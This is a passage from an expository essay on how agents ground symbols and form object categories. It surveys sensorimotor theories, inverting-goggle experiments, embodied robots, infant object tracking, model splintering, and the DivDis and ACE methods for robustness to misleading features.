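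Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the whole approach. Cojocariu draws on the enactivist tradition in philosophy and holds that living organisms achieve grounding by dealing with a world that matters to them. They can do this without representing anything, and language builds on this connection to the world but can't create it. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee. Cojocariu argues that it isn't convincing for a system selected for suitable language, which gets its connection to the world from the people who rate it. Cojocariu concludes that no test carried out in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

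That conclusion seems right about conversation, since a good enough speaker could pass any conversational test. But the Othello researchers tested their network by altering its internal states and watching what changed. Such experiments can show that a state tracks the board and guides the output, though they can't persuade someone who thinks grounding requires a living body.

The two conditions might also be too permissive. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary asked how a language model differs from a controller that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, since engineers also tune the controller's internal states for successful behaviour. The selection condition also makes meaning depend entirely on the past. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained network happened by chance to have the same weights as a trained one, its states would be about nothing, even though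 it would give the same answers. A little further training could start to give those states content. This is strange, but without some history it is hard to see what would make any of the untrained network's answers a mistake.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had set a stricter standard in a 2005 review of 15 years of work on symbol grounding. They argued that a solution must not let the agent start with any meanings or receive them from someone who already has them. The agent may have other resources of its own, such as senses and the ability to compute. They concluded that none of the proposals they reviewed met this condition. Harnad's learner, for example, gets feedback about names from a teacher who already knows what they mean.

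Language models fail this test because the text and ratings they are trained on come from people who mean something by them. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the most basic meanings have to arise from things without meaning, but they don't claim that a language model's states are basic in this sense. They ask whether the states have meaning now, wherever it came from. A child who learns about uranium at school would also fail Taddeo and Floridi's test, yet nobody concludes that the child's thoughts are about nothing. The test is better suited to explaining how meaning could first arise. Even Beer's agent may not pass it, because Beer wrote the program that told circles from diamonds and scored the agent's performance. The mayfly avoids this problem because natural selection worked without anyone labeling the water.

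## Sensorimotor and embodied accounts of objects

Theories of reference such as Millikan's and Neander's take a state inside the agent as given and explain what it is about. The four accounts in this section explain what lets an agent treat part of its experience as an object, or as a kind of object, in the first place. Between them, they appeal to the way input changes as the agent moves, to re-enacted perception, to behaviour, and to tracking a thing through space. None relies only on static features such as colour or width, so each should survive some feature shifts that would defeat the lemon gate but fail under others.

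### Objects as regularities of movement

When an eye moves along a long straight line, the pattern of light on the retina stays the same, because every receptor that was on the line is still on it. When the eye moves across the line, the pattern changes. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, point out that scrambling the optic nerve would change the pattern the brain receives, but that pattern would still stay the same when the eye moved along the line and change when it moved across.

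O'Regan and Noë think that seeing consists in practical knowledge of such sensorimotor regularities, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) compares perceiving to the way a blind person gets to know a cluttered space bit by bit by tapping through it. A coin's image is usually an ellipse. On this view, the coin looks round because of the way that image narrows and widens as the coin turns. O'Regan and Noë mention a patient who was born blind, gained sight through surgery, and was surprised by how much a coin changed shape when it turned.

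In *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features*, Laflaquière (2018) tested the example of the line with a simulated agent whose eye had 25 light-sensitive cells in random positions. Each cell turned brightness into a number by its own arbitrary formula, so a plain grey patch gave 25 unrelated numbers, just as a random pattern would. The agent made 1,000 small movements over each of 2,000 patches. On nearly plain patches, hardly any movement changed the numbers. On patches that went gradually from dark to light, movements in one direction left the numbers unchanged, and the agent identified that direction correctly. It could therefore tell plain patches from edge-like ones without any information about how its cells worked.

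### A definition of an object

Laflaquière and Hemion (2016), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, had already applied the idea to whole objects. Their agent starts out knowing nothing about its sensors, its body or the world. They define object k as

Oₖ = {{sᵢ}, {Δmᵢⱼ}}, where P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ) ≥ α for all i and j

Each sᵢ is a sensory state, and Δmᵢⱼ is the movement that leads from sᵢ to sⱼ. P is the probability that the agent ends up in sⱼ if it makes this movement from sᵢ. The threshold α is high, and its exact value depends on how noisy the agent's world is. An object is thus a set of sensory states that the agent can predict from one another, given its own movements, wherever the object is. Someone who sees the cap of a bottle can predict that looking further down will bring the label into view, but can't predict what will be next to the bottle.

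In their first simulation, the world was a row of 150 cells, each containing a number from 1 to 10. The object was a block of 40 cells whose numbers never changed, and the agent's sensor read three neighbouring cells at a time. Suppose the sensor reads 2-9-4 and then, six cells to the right, 3-8-3. If both readings come from the object, the second will follow the first in every scene. If one comes from the background, the second will stop following the first once the object moves. The agent estimated P as the share of scenes in which the transition held.

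To save computing time, the agent considered only readings whose middle number stood out, and it found 27 of these in the first scene. After the object had moved 350 times, seven of them formed a group in which every transition had the highest possible probability, and this group was the object. The background stayed the same, so it also formed a group, but a looser one because the object sometimes covered part of it. When Laflaquière and Hemion gave the background a 5 per cent chance of changing between scenes, the background's transitions became improbable. In a second simulation, the agent found all three square objects on a two-dimensional grid.

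### Types without individuals

*Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures as a Prerequisite for the Discovery of Objects* (Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière, 2018) tested the limits of this method in a grid of 20 by 20 random pixels containing two objects, also made of random pixels. In any single picture, the objects looked just like the background. They differed from it only in keeping their pattern when they moved. After 30 million steps, the agent had sorted its sensory states into three groups, one for each object and one for the background. When the researchers removed the record of the agent's movements and kept only the sequence of readings, the agent no longer found the objects.

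They then changed the world in various ways.

| Simulated world | What the agent found |
|---|---|
| Up to four objects | The right number of objects |
| Five or more objects, often covering one another | No clear groups |
| Two separate objects that always move together | One object |
| Two identical objects | One object |
| A background that never changes | An extra object |
| Objects smaller than the sensor | No objects |
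| Two objects that the agent can turn by 90 degrees | Both objects |

The result with identical objects shows that the agent recognises types but not individuals. Two copies give the same readings and support the same predictions, so the agent cannot distinguish them. Le Hir and colleagues suggest that it would need memory and a sense of position to do so.

These types are also much narrower than ordinary categories. Two lemons with different blemishes would give different readings, so on the formal definition they would be two unrelated objects. This is a serious problem for explaining how an agent learns the category "lemon". O'Regan and Noë answer that the brain extracts general laws from the changes it encounters. For example, moving along an edge leaves the readings unchanged, whatever the edge's colour. Perhaps all lemons share a more complicated law of this sort, but the simulations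 don't show an agent finding one.

### What happens when the sensor changes

Laflaquière and Hemion say that their definition doesn't depend on the agent's hardware, and would work for touch as well as for sight. This is easy to show for one kind of change. Suppose a new sensor replaces every state s with another state f(s), always in the same way, and never gives two states the same replacement. Then

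P(f(sᵢ), Δmᵢⱼ, f(sⱼ)) = P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ)

because f only renames the states. An agent that began learning with the new sensor would find the same objects.

The same regularities still hold after the sensor changes, but an agent that learned them with the old sensor has to learn them again. It stored its predictions in terms of the old readings, so the new readings match either no prediction or the wrong one. On this account, a learned category should survive a move to a new background, and the agent should be able to rebuild it after a fixed change to the sensor. Changing light is harder, because the same surface then gives different readings from one scene to the next. Laflaquière and Hemion list lighting, noise and the rotation of objects among the problems they had not yet solved. The definition also assumes that objects are rigid, so it would fail for a cat that curls up.

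### Inverting goggles

People who wear goggles that turn the world upside down have to learn again in this way. When they look up by moving only their eyes, their eyes receive an upside-down version of what they would normally receive by looking down. When they tilt their head up, the goggles tilt too, and their eyes receive an upside-down version of what they would normally receive after the same tilt. The goggles therefore do more than rename sensory states, because they swap the effects of some movements but not others. The effects of movement are still predictable, but many of the wearer's old predictions are wrong.

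*The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler carried out at Innsbruck from the 1930s, in which people wore goggles that turned their view upside down. For the first three days, the wearers made constant mistakes, such as holding cups upside down for someone to fill and stepping over ceiling lamps. By about the fifth day, an object might suddenly look upright when they traced its shape with their hands. From the sixth day, they reportedly saw the world upright all the time and behaved normally. When they took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes.

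A 1999 experiment in Frankfurt challenged this account. Four men wore goggles with inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they could ride bicycles, but none of them said that the world looked upright. Another test didn't depend on the men's descriptions. A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and looks like a hollow when it is upside down. Three men kept giving the answers that fitted an upside-down image, while the fourth man's answers became ambiguous from the fifth day. Brain scans found no reversal in the map of the visual field in the early visual areas. The men felt dizzy when they took the goggles off, but they had no trouble readjusting to normal vision.

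This is awkward for the sensorimotor account, because if seeing things upright only took mastering the new regularities, men who could cycle through a town should have seen it upright. But O'Regan and Noë expect people to adapt one skill at a time. One of Kohler's wearers, after 18 days with goggles that swapped left and right, saw cars driving on the correct side of the road but saw their number plates in mirror writing. Upside-down candles turned upright for some wearers when someone lit them, since flames go up. The men in Frankfurt had not mastered everything either, and on the last day they still took twice as long as normal to copy a model made of building bricks.

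The answer fits the reports, but it makes the theory harder to test because it doesn't specify in advance which skills have to adapt before the world looks upright. Degenaar (2014), who wore left-right inverting glasses, argues in *Through the inverting glass* that the dispute rests on the misleading idea of a picture in the head, and that a finer sensorimotor analysis can resolve it. *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision* proposes a test with scrambled vision. This test might separate the theories better, because O'Regan and Noë's example of the scrambled optic nerve suggests that people should be able to learn to see even with scrambled input.

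The goggle experiments show that people can relearn how their movements change what they see, largely by moving and touching things. We learn less from them about object categories than about direction, because someone who holds a cup upside down to have it filled has still recognised it as a cup.

### Concepts as re-enacted perception

In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), Lawrence Barsalou proposed that thinking about a lemon when none is present partly re-creates the brain activity of seeing, smelling, tasting and holding one. Many psychologists had assumed instead that the brain translates perception into abstract symbols and then thinks with those.

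In this account, attention picks out parts of an experience, such as a lemon's colour or sour taste, and memory records which parts of the brain were active together. After many encounters with lemons, the stored patterns form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can simulate a lemon in different ways to suit the situation, such as whole on a tree or sliced in a drink. To recognise something, the brain finds the simulator that can best reproduce what the senses are receiving, whereas Harnad's filter discards most of that input.

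Some evidence comes from how quickly people check simple facts. In 2003 Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou reported that people confirm that a blender can be loud more quickly after confirming that leaves rustle than after confirming that cranberries are tart. Loudness and rustling both concern hearing, while tartness concerns taste, so people seem to take slightly longer when they switch from one sense to another. But the same result could occur if the brain stored facts as abstract symbols and kept those about sounds close together, so the experiment supports Barsalou's account without ruling out this alternative.

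Categories of this kind should be robust when one cue fails, because a lime that has turned yellow still smells and tastes like a lime. The categories should be weakest for features that a person has never perceived, since there is nothing to re-enact. People blind from birth provide a test of this second prediction, because they know about colour only from other people.

Blind people evidently learn more about colour than a list of facts. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but that both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

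In an earlier experiment, in 2007, Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked blind and sighted people to pick the odd one out from sets of three things. Colour influenced sighted people's judgements about fruit and vegetables, but not blind people's. Even blind participants who knew the colours well did not use them to decide which items belonged together.

So the claim that all knowledge of a feature consists of re-enacting it looks wrong. Barsalou's defenders can reply that blind people re-enact other experiences, such as conversations about colour or the feel of a ripe banana, and Barsalou's later work gives language a larger role. But if re-enacting a conversation is enough to understand colour, the theory places few limits on which experiences a concept needs. The more modest claim, that perceiving a feature affects how readily people use it to sort things, is much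 more plausible.

Language models learn even more of what they know from words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu, Ping Li and colleagues compared ratings of about 4,400 words by people and by models from OpenAI and Google. The ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use the hand, foot or another body part to interact with it. The models agreed with people most on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory ratings, and least on those about movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

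Barsalou's account would predict that order. The result is limited, though, because the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and because a model could misjudge how much people use their feet with a ball and still identify balls well. Blind people's knowledge of colour also shows that language can convey a lot about a sense the learner lacks, so the models' poor ratings don't prove that words could never have taught them better.

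### Categories as things an agent does

Some researchers think that a simple agent doesn't need an inner concept of an object. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, describe a gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. The bag flows around whatever it presses against, and a pump then sucks out the air so that the coffee locks into place. The gripper can pick up objects of many shapes without sensing what they are.

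Sorting requires more than this, but it may not require an inner label. In 1997 Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier built mobile robots that learned to tell small wooden cylinders from large ones. A still view was a poor guide to size, so the robots moved around each cylinder. They had to turn more sharply around a small one, so their own movement produced a clear signal of its size. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report that nobody can point to where "small" or "large" is stored in the robots' control systems, and they make the same point about Beer's circle-catching agent. They conclude that the categories are behaviours, so a cylinder is small if the robot can grasp it and large if it can't.

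Categories like these should still work after changes that don't affect what the agent can do. Painting the cylinders red, for example, would not change how sharply the robot has to turn. But a change to the robot's own body could break the categories even if the objects stayed the same. If its wheels slipped, the robot might misjudge the turn, and with a wider gripper, its old category "small" would leave out cylinders the robot could now pick up.

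Critics doubt that this approach works for anything much harder than sorting cylinders, arguing that complex tasks need clearly identifiable representations that an agent can arrange in a hierarchy. Hoffmann and Pfeifer reply that distinct states can develop from movement itself. A running animal settles into a trot or a gallop and returns to it after a stumble, so each gait is a stable pattern separate from the others. An agent could treat such patterns as simple symbols and build on them.

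Harnad's mushroom pickers illustrate a further difficulty. They pick edible mushrooms and toadstools with the same movement, and only eating reveals the difference, but they need to know which is which before acting. Hoffmann and Pfeifer suggest that an agent could do this by predicting the results of an action without carrying it out. They mention a robot that distinguishes open passages from dead ends by rehearsing the drive internally. Such rehearsal makes the account more plausible for complex agents, but it also brings back something very like an inner representation. Hoffmann and Pfeifer accept this, and are willing to call a rehearsal a representation when it stands for something not currently present. Other embodied theorists, including many enactivists, would resist this.

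### A robot that explores before it names

In *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot*, Henry and Kennington (2024) wanted a robot to form categories before learning words for them, as they think children do. They put a small toy robot called Cozmo in a white arena with a toy cat and a toy elephant. In each of 300 rounds, the robot rotated, drove up to 80 millimetres forwards or backwards, looked, and returned to the centre.

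The robot predicted what it would see after each movement. To model curiosity, it favoured the kinds of movement for which its predictions were improving. It also divided its possible movements into regions. Whenever a region had collected too many observations, the robot split it in two, choosing the split that made the views within each half as similar as possible. The final regions served as unnamed categories.

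The robot ended up with 16 categories. To check whether they were distinct enough to name, Henry and Kennington trained a simple classifier for each one and tested it on a new view from each category. The classifiers chose the right category for 5 of the 16 views, or 6 with a different vision system. Random guessing would get about one right. Henry and Kennington consider many of the errors excusable because the confused categories contained nearly identical pictures. That is reasonable, but about half the answers in each test were the same category, so several categories were probably not distinct enough to name.

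One category was roughly the view of the cat after the robot turned a certain way and drove close to it, so the categories also didn't quite match "cat" and "elephant". Henry and Kennington found that the robot formed sensible categories wherever they placed the toys, but the toys stayed still during each experiment. If someone moved the cat afterwards, the old region of movements would lead to a blank wall. The robot would have to discover that the same toy can turn up in different categories.

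The first vision system included CLIP, so captions had already shaped what the robot treated as similar. The second system relied much less on labels, but it needed a brightness rule to ignore the white walls, and it sometimes missed the cat. The experiment shows that a robot can organise its views around its own movements, but not that it can discover objects from raw sensor readings.

### Following a thing without knowing what it is

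In the remaining account, an agent picks out a thing and follows it through space before working out what kind of thing it is, the reverse of the usual order. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies start out expecting objects to hold together, move along continuous paths, and affect one another only on contact.

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, the babies treated them as one object. They later looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at a complete rod, as if the gap surprised them. They did this even when the visible parts differed in shape and colour, but not when the rod was still. Similarly, Le Hir and colleagues' simulated agent treated two patterns that always moved together as one object.

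Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the adult visual system has a small number of indexes, perhaps four or five, each of which stays attached to an object. An index refers to its object without describing it, as the word "that" does.

Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested the idea in 1988 with identical shapes on a screen. A few flashed briefly to mark them as targets, and then all the shapes moved unpredictably. People could usually keep track of about four targets, even though they could not use colour or shape to distinguish them. Pylyshyn later found that people who had tracked the targets successfully often could not say which target was which. They knew that a shape was one of the targets, but not whether it was the one that had started in the top corner.

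Tracking should therefore survive a complete change of features, as long as the object moves continuously. People can take something in the sky for a bird and then for a plane, and know all along that it is the same thing. But tracking should fail when the thing being tracked stops behaving like an object. Kristy vanMarle and Brian Scholl reported in 2003 that people were much worse at tracking shapes that seemed to pour from one place to another, like a liquid, than shapes that moved as a whole.

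An index depends on features in one sense, because the visual system has to detect an edge or a movement before it can attach an index to anything. Pylyshyn accepts that features cause the index to attach, but denies that the index describes the object by them. Philosophers draw the same distinction between what triggers a state and what the state is about. Tal Makovski and Yuhong Jiang reported in 2009 that people track objects better when each has a different colour, which is evidence that features also help once tracking has begun. People seem able to track objects without features, but use them when they are available.

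### One duck or two things?

In *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996), Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested whether babies use an object's kind to decide how many objects there are. Babies watched a toy, such as a duck, come out from one side of a screen and go back, and then a different toy, such as a ball, do the same on the other side. An adult would conclude that two objects were behind the screen. When the screen came down to reveal only one, 12-month-olds looked longer, as though they had expected two, but 10-month-olds did not. The younger babies did look longer if they had first seen both toys at the same time, one on each side.

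At ten months, babies in this experiment used position to count objects but didn't use the difference between a duck and a ball. This suggests that a baby can have the idea of an individual thing before using kinds to tell one thing from another. In a later experiment by Xu, nine-month-olds succeeded when they heard a different name for each toy but failed when they heard the same name for both, so hearing different names may help babies use kinds this way.

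Other researchers think that Xu and Carey's task is too demanding to show what babies can do. Teresa Wilcox used simpler events and reported in 1999 that babies use shape and size to distinguish objects at four and a half months, pattern at seven and a half, and colour only at eleven and a half. Xu and Carey's defenders can reply that noticing a change in shape is different from knowing that ducks don't turn into balls. That distinction is fair, but it's still uncertain at what age kinds begin to matter. Both sides agree that babies can follow an object before they use all of its visible features.

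Tracking lets a baby treat two identical toys seen side by side as separate individuals, whereas Le Hir and colleagues' agent treats them as one pattern. But tracking alone doesn't determine what an object is, so an agent that tracks a lemon along the conveyor belt still has to decide which bin it belongs in. Tracking also ends when an object has been out of sight for too long. If a toy comes back the next day, only its features or its surroundings can show whether it is the same one.

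### Vision models that separate objects

Engineers have built a similar division into some vision models. These object-centred models represent a scene as a set of separate objects instead of one mixed description. In a common design called slot attention, a small number of "slots" compete to represent different parts of the picture, and the model is trained to reconstruct the whole picture from all the slots together. Ideally, one slot represents the cow and another represents the grass.

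*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), by Alexander Rubinstein, Ameya Prabhu and colleagues, tested whether this separation prevents errors caused by misleading backgrounds. It compared slot models with a simpler method, in which a general segmentation program cuts each object out of the picture and a standard network classifies it. The simpler method did much better. It also found objects well in kinds of pictures it had not been trained on, which had been a main aim of slot models.

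A model may not need special slots even to represent which parts belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Yihao Li, Konrad Kording and colleagues examined ordinary vision networks that divide a picture into small patches. They could tell from a network's internal states whether two patches came from the same object, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The information was much weaker in networks trained only to name the objects in ImageNet pictures than in networks trained without labels. Removing this information made the networks perform worse, so they were evidently using it.

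Both studies support the idea that finding an object and naming it are different tasks. Cutting the cow out of the picture removes the grass as a cue, which should prevent the error Hornischer describes. But the network still has to recognise the cow from its shape, colour and texture, and any of these could be a shortcut too. For example, cutting out a lime that has ripened to yellow doesn't change its colour, so a network that relies on green to recognise limes could still misname it.

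## Revising the features a category relies on

A network that misnames yellow limes because it relies on green has to switch to a different feature and needs evidence about which one to use. That evidence might come from another cue, people's answers to its queries, or the new pictures themselves.

### A crude detector as teacher

Like chicks, goslings imprint soon after hatching. They nearly always follow their mother, but a gosling separated from her may imprint on a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sketches a mechanism that could produce this behaviour. A gosling learns to recognise its mother only after hatching, so its genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do the recognising, or connect those neurons to an urge to follow her. Byrnes proposes that the genes supply a crude detector,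 which then trains a better one:

1. An innate detector in the optic tectum, a visual area of the bird's brain, responds to roughly mother-like objects.
2. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each response sends a teaching signal to a second detector that receives much richer visual information. The signal adjusts this detector so that whatever the gosling is looking at gets a high score.
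3. After this critical period, the adjustments stop permanently.
4. The second detector's output travels along a fixed connection, which the genes can link to a reward for staying close to the object and looking at it.

The learned detector could become more accurate than the innate one that trains it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the innate detector responds to 90 per cent of glimpses of the mother and 20 per cent of glimpses of a passing duck, and that its errors are random. A learner that can tell the two birds apart will come to score the mother at about 0.9 and the duck at about 0.2, and any threshold between those scores separates them perfectly. But if the innate detector also responds to 90 per cent of glimpses of a boot, the boot will score about 0.9 as well, and more examples won't help. A crude cue can therefore train a better category only if its errors are unsystematic,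 or if the things that wrongly trigger it are absent during training.

Once the adjustments stop, a box that sets off the innate detector can't change what the gosling follows, but a gosling that has already imprinted on a box can't correct its mistake. In Byrnes's sketch of young children's fear of strangers, the learning has no cut-off. An innate detector of adults triggers fear by default, but the child gradually learns that a particular adult is safe, and this expectation overrides the fear.

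Byrnes considers the imprinting sketch plausible but hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether it is correct. One test would be to silence the innate detector, which should prevent imprinting if done before the critical period but leave the attachment intact if done afterwards. The result might be hard to interpret, because the tectum also contributes to a bird's ordinary vision. A gentler test would be to raise goslings with objects that they can see well but that the innate detector doesn't respond to. If the sketch is correct, the goslings shouldn't imprint on them.

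Older research on chicks supports part of the idea. Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe reported in 1984 that damage to one area of the forebrain impaired imprinting on a red box much more than imprinting on a stuffed junglefowl. This suggests that chicks have an inborn preference for hen-like things as well as a learned preference, but not that the inborn preference trains the learned one. The fixed timetable also looks too simple, since chicks kept in the dark can imprint later than usual.

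### When a concept splinters

A detector that never changes works for goslings because their mothers don't change much, but other concepts have to keep working through larger changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people used to define as the heart stopping. A police robot using this definition would arrest heart surgeons. The definition worked while a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, but modern surgeons can stop a heart without causing either.

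Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the term "model splintering" for what happens when features or concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the next. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new model while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues think that every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, so any such concept could splinter. Putnam would have disagreed about water. He thought water has a hidden nature that its familiar features only indicate. Even if he was right, a machine that learns from examples starts with only the features.

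Armstrong represents a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas. E is the set of environments, or combinations of feature values, in which the model is valid. Q gives the probability of some facts given others, written Q(E₁ | E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are subsets of E.

A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers all the same environments and its predictions there are at least as good. A map q links the two by taking each detailed environment to the coarser one it belongs to. To compare predictions, Armstrong translates those of the new model back into the old terms:

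Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) contains every detailed environment that the old model would have placed in E₁.

For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to its amount n, where R is a constant. It treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds two numbers for each gas, b for the space its molecules take up and a for the attraction between them:

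(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of any gas in one litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. The newer equation gives 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The single old environment therefore becomes at least two, and q maps both back to it by omitting the type of gas.

"Pressure" still has one obvious meaning in the new model, so nothing has splintered yet. Suppose R is a function defined on the old features, such as a count of the red objects in a room. An extension R* has to agree with R wherever the old model applied, so R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for each detailed environment e* that q maps to an old one. The refinement splinters R if several natural extensions satisfy this condition but disagree elsewhere. Without the word "natural", everything would splinter, because there is always a contrived extension such as "count the red objects, except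 this one". Armstrong admits that the definition depends on vague terms like "natural" and "simply".

### Bleggs and rubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* describes a factory where workers sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. "Bleggs" are blue, furry and egg-shaped, while "rubes" are red, smooth cubes. Bleggs also glow in the dark and contain vanadium, while rubes don't glow and contain palladium. Then a purple object arrives. Armstrong reuses the example but gives the job to a robot.

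The robot trains on ordinary bleggs and rubes, which a person labels by colour alone. It detects colour, texture, shape and glow. If each feature counts as 1 when it is typical of a rube and 0 when it is typical of a blegg, the robot could learn any rule of the form

score = α × red + β × smooth + γ × cube + δ × dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Every such rule scores each rube 1 and each blegg 0. Weights can be negative, as in one of Armstrong's examples, cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red, which subtracts 1 if an object is red but still sorts the training objects perfectly. The table compares it with three simpler rules.

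| Object | Red only | Smooth only | Equal weights | Armstrong's odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red, furry, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

The rules give conflicting classifications for all three mixed objects, so "rube" splinters when they appear. The robot can detect the conflict without knowing which rule is right.

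Armstrong recommends checking each new model against the original training objects instead of the robot's latest rule. Suppose the training objects were all red cubes or blue eggs, and an early version of the robot, which detects only colour, learned the rule "red". It then enters a world that contains red eggs. When it later learns to detect shape, "red" will seem unambiguous if it looks only at its current rule, but if it goes back to the training objects, it will find that "cube" fitted them just as well.

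The right bin for a furry red cube depends on the purpose of the sorting. If the factory wants palladium, the robot could cut some of these cubes open to find out which features occur with the metal. If customers just want red ornaments, the metal doesn't matter. The labels are consistent with both purposes, so someone has to tell the robot which one applies.

One reader of Armstrong's account pointed out that ordinary objects can cause problems too. Suppose the factory manager keeps one blegg and one rube in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave them alone, but Armstrong's definition treats an exception for two particular objects as an unnatural extension.

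### Black cats and white dogs

Another reader objected that Armstrong had treated two different events as one. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs in small colour pictures, but every cat in training is black and every dog is white. It learns to go by colour, so it labels a white cat "dog", even though its features and probabilities haven't changed. The reader concluded that splintering is a change a learning system makes to itself when it refines its model, and that an agent can encounter new conditions without it.

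Armstrong asked why distinguishing the two kinds of failure mattered, since insights about one might help with the other. The reader replied that engineers can prevent the first kind by improving the agent's surroundings or helping it detect unfamiliar conditions, but have to change how the system learns to prevent the second. The reader agreed that the remedies after a failure, such as switching the agent off, might be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself while it kept running.

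Armstrong's formal model covers the white cat, because under its definition a move to a larger set of environments is a refinement even if the features stay the same. But the cat program doesn't represent that larger set, so the program itself hasn't refined anything. An agent that checks for splintering only when it revises its own model would therefore miss the white cat. To notice the problem, it needs a second rule that fits the training pictures but gives a different answer for white cats.

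### Learning more than one rule

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method for learning such rules, called DivDis. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis trains a network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads have to label the training pictures correctly, but their answers to a set of new, unlabelled pictures should be statistically independent. Training therefore reduces the mutual information between their answers a and b:

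I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. Ideally, one head learns to recognise the animal and the other the background.

Someone then has to choose between the heads. In DivDis, they do this by labelling the pictures where the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert. With two categories, exactly one head is right about each of these pictures. If the better head is right about 90 per cent of them, one label identifies it 90 per cent of the time, three labels 97 per cent and five labels 99 per cent. If the heads disagree on only a tenth of all the pictures, choosing pictures at random would take about ten times as many labels. A person could also choose a head without new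 labels by looking at which part of a picture influences it, but this depends on knowing what the category is for.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In their training pictures, the background always matched the bird. An ordinary pair of networks was 34.8 per cent accurate on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and DivDis was 82.4 per cent accurate on its worst. With four labelled pictures from the new conditions, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. It also scored over 75 per cent on the pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, where standard methods did no better than chance.

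*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains its classifiers to disagree as much as possible. Neither was best in every case, and the performance of both depended heavily on how often the misleading feature still matched the category in the unlabelled pictures. If bird and background mismatch in only a tenth of those pictures, a method designed for more disagreement may make the heads differ over something irrelevant.

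Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to avoid this by encouraging disagreement on only some of the pictures. Their method, ACE, finds the new pictures on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those. The user sets a minimum share of pictures on which the two features should indicate different categories. The table gives results for the standard version of Waterbirds, in which a few training pictures break the pattern.

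| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, minimum share 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, minimum share 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is no larger than the variation between runs. Its better accuracy on backgrounds is more convincing, and suggests that its second head learned a separate concept. The results also depend on tuning, since Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0 per cent for DivDis on the worst group when they tuned it with labelled pictures from the new conditions. Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI, partly funded the ACE study.

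ACE's weak point is the minimum share. If it is too low, the heads may not separate properly, and if it is too high, they must disagree about pictures on which the true concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE's loss on new pictures is useful for choosing this setting, but they chose their cut-off partly by looking at the correct answers. They also warn that heads can still learn to disagree over unrelated features.

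### Asking and acting cautiously

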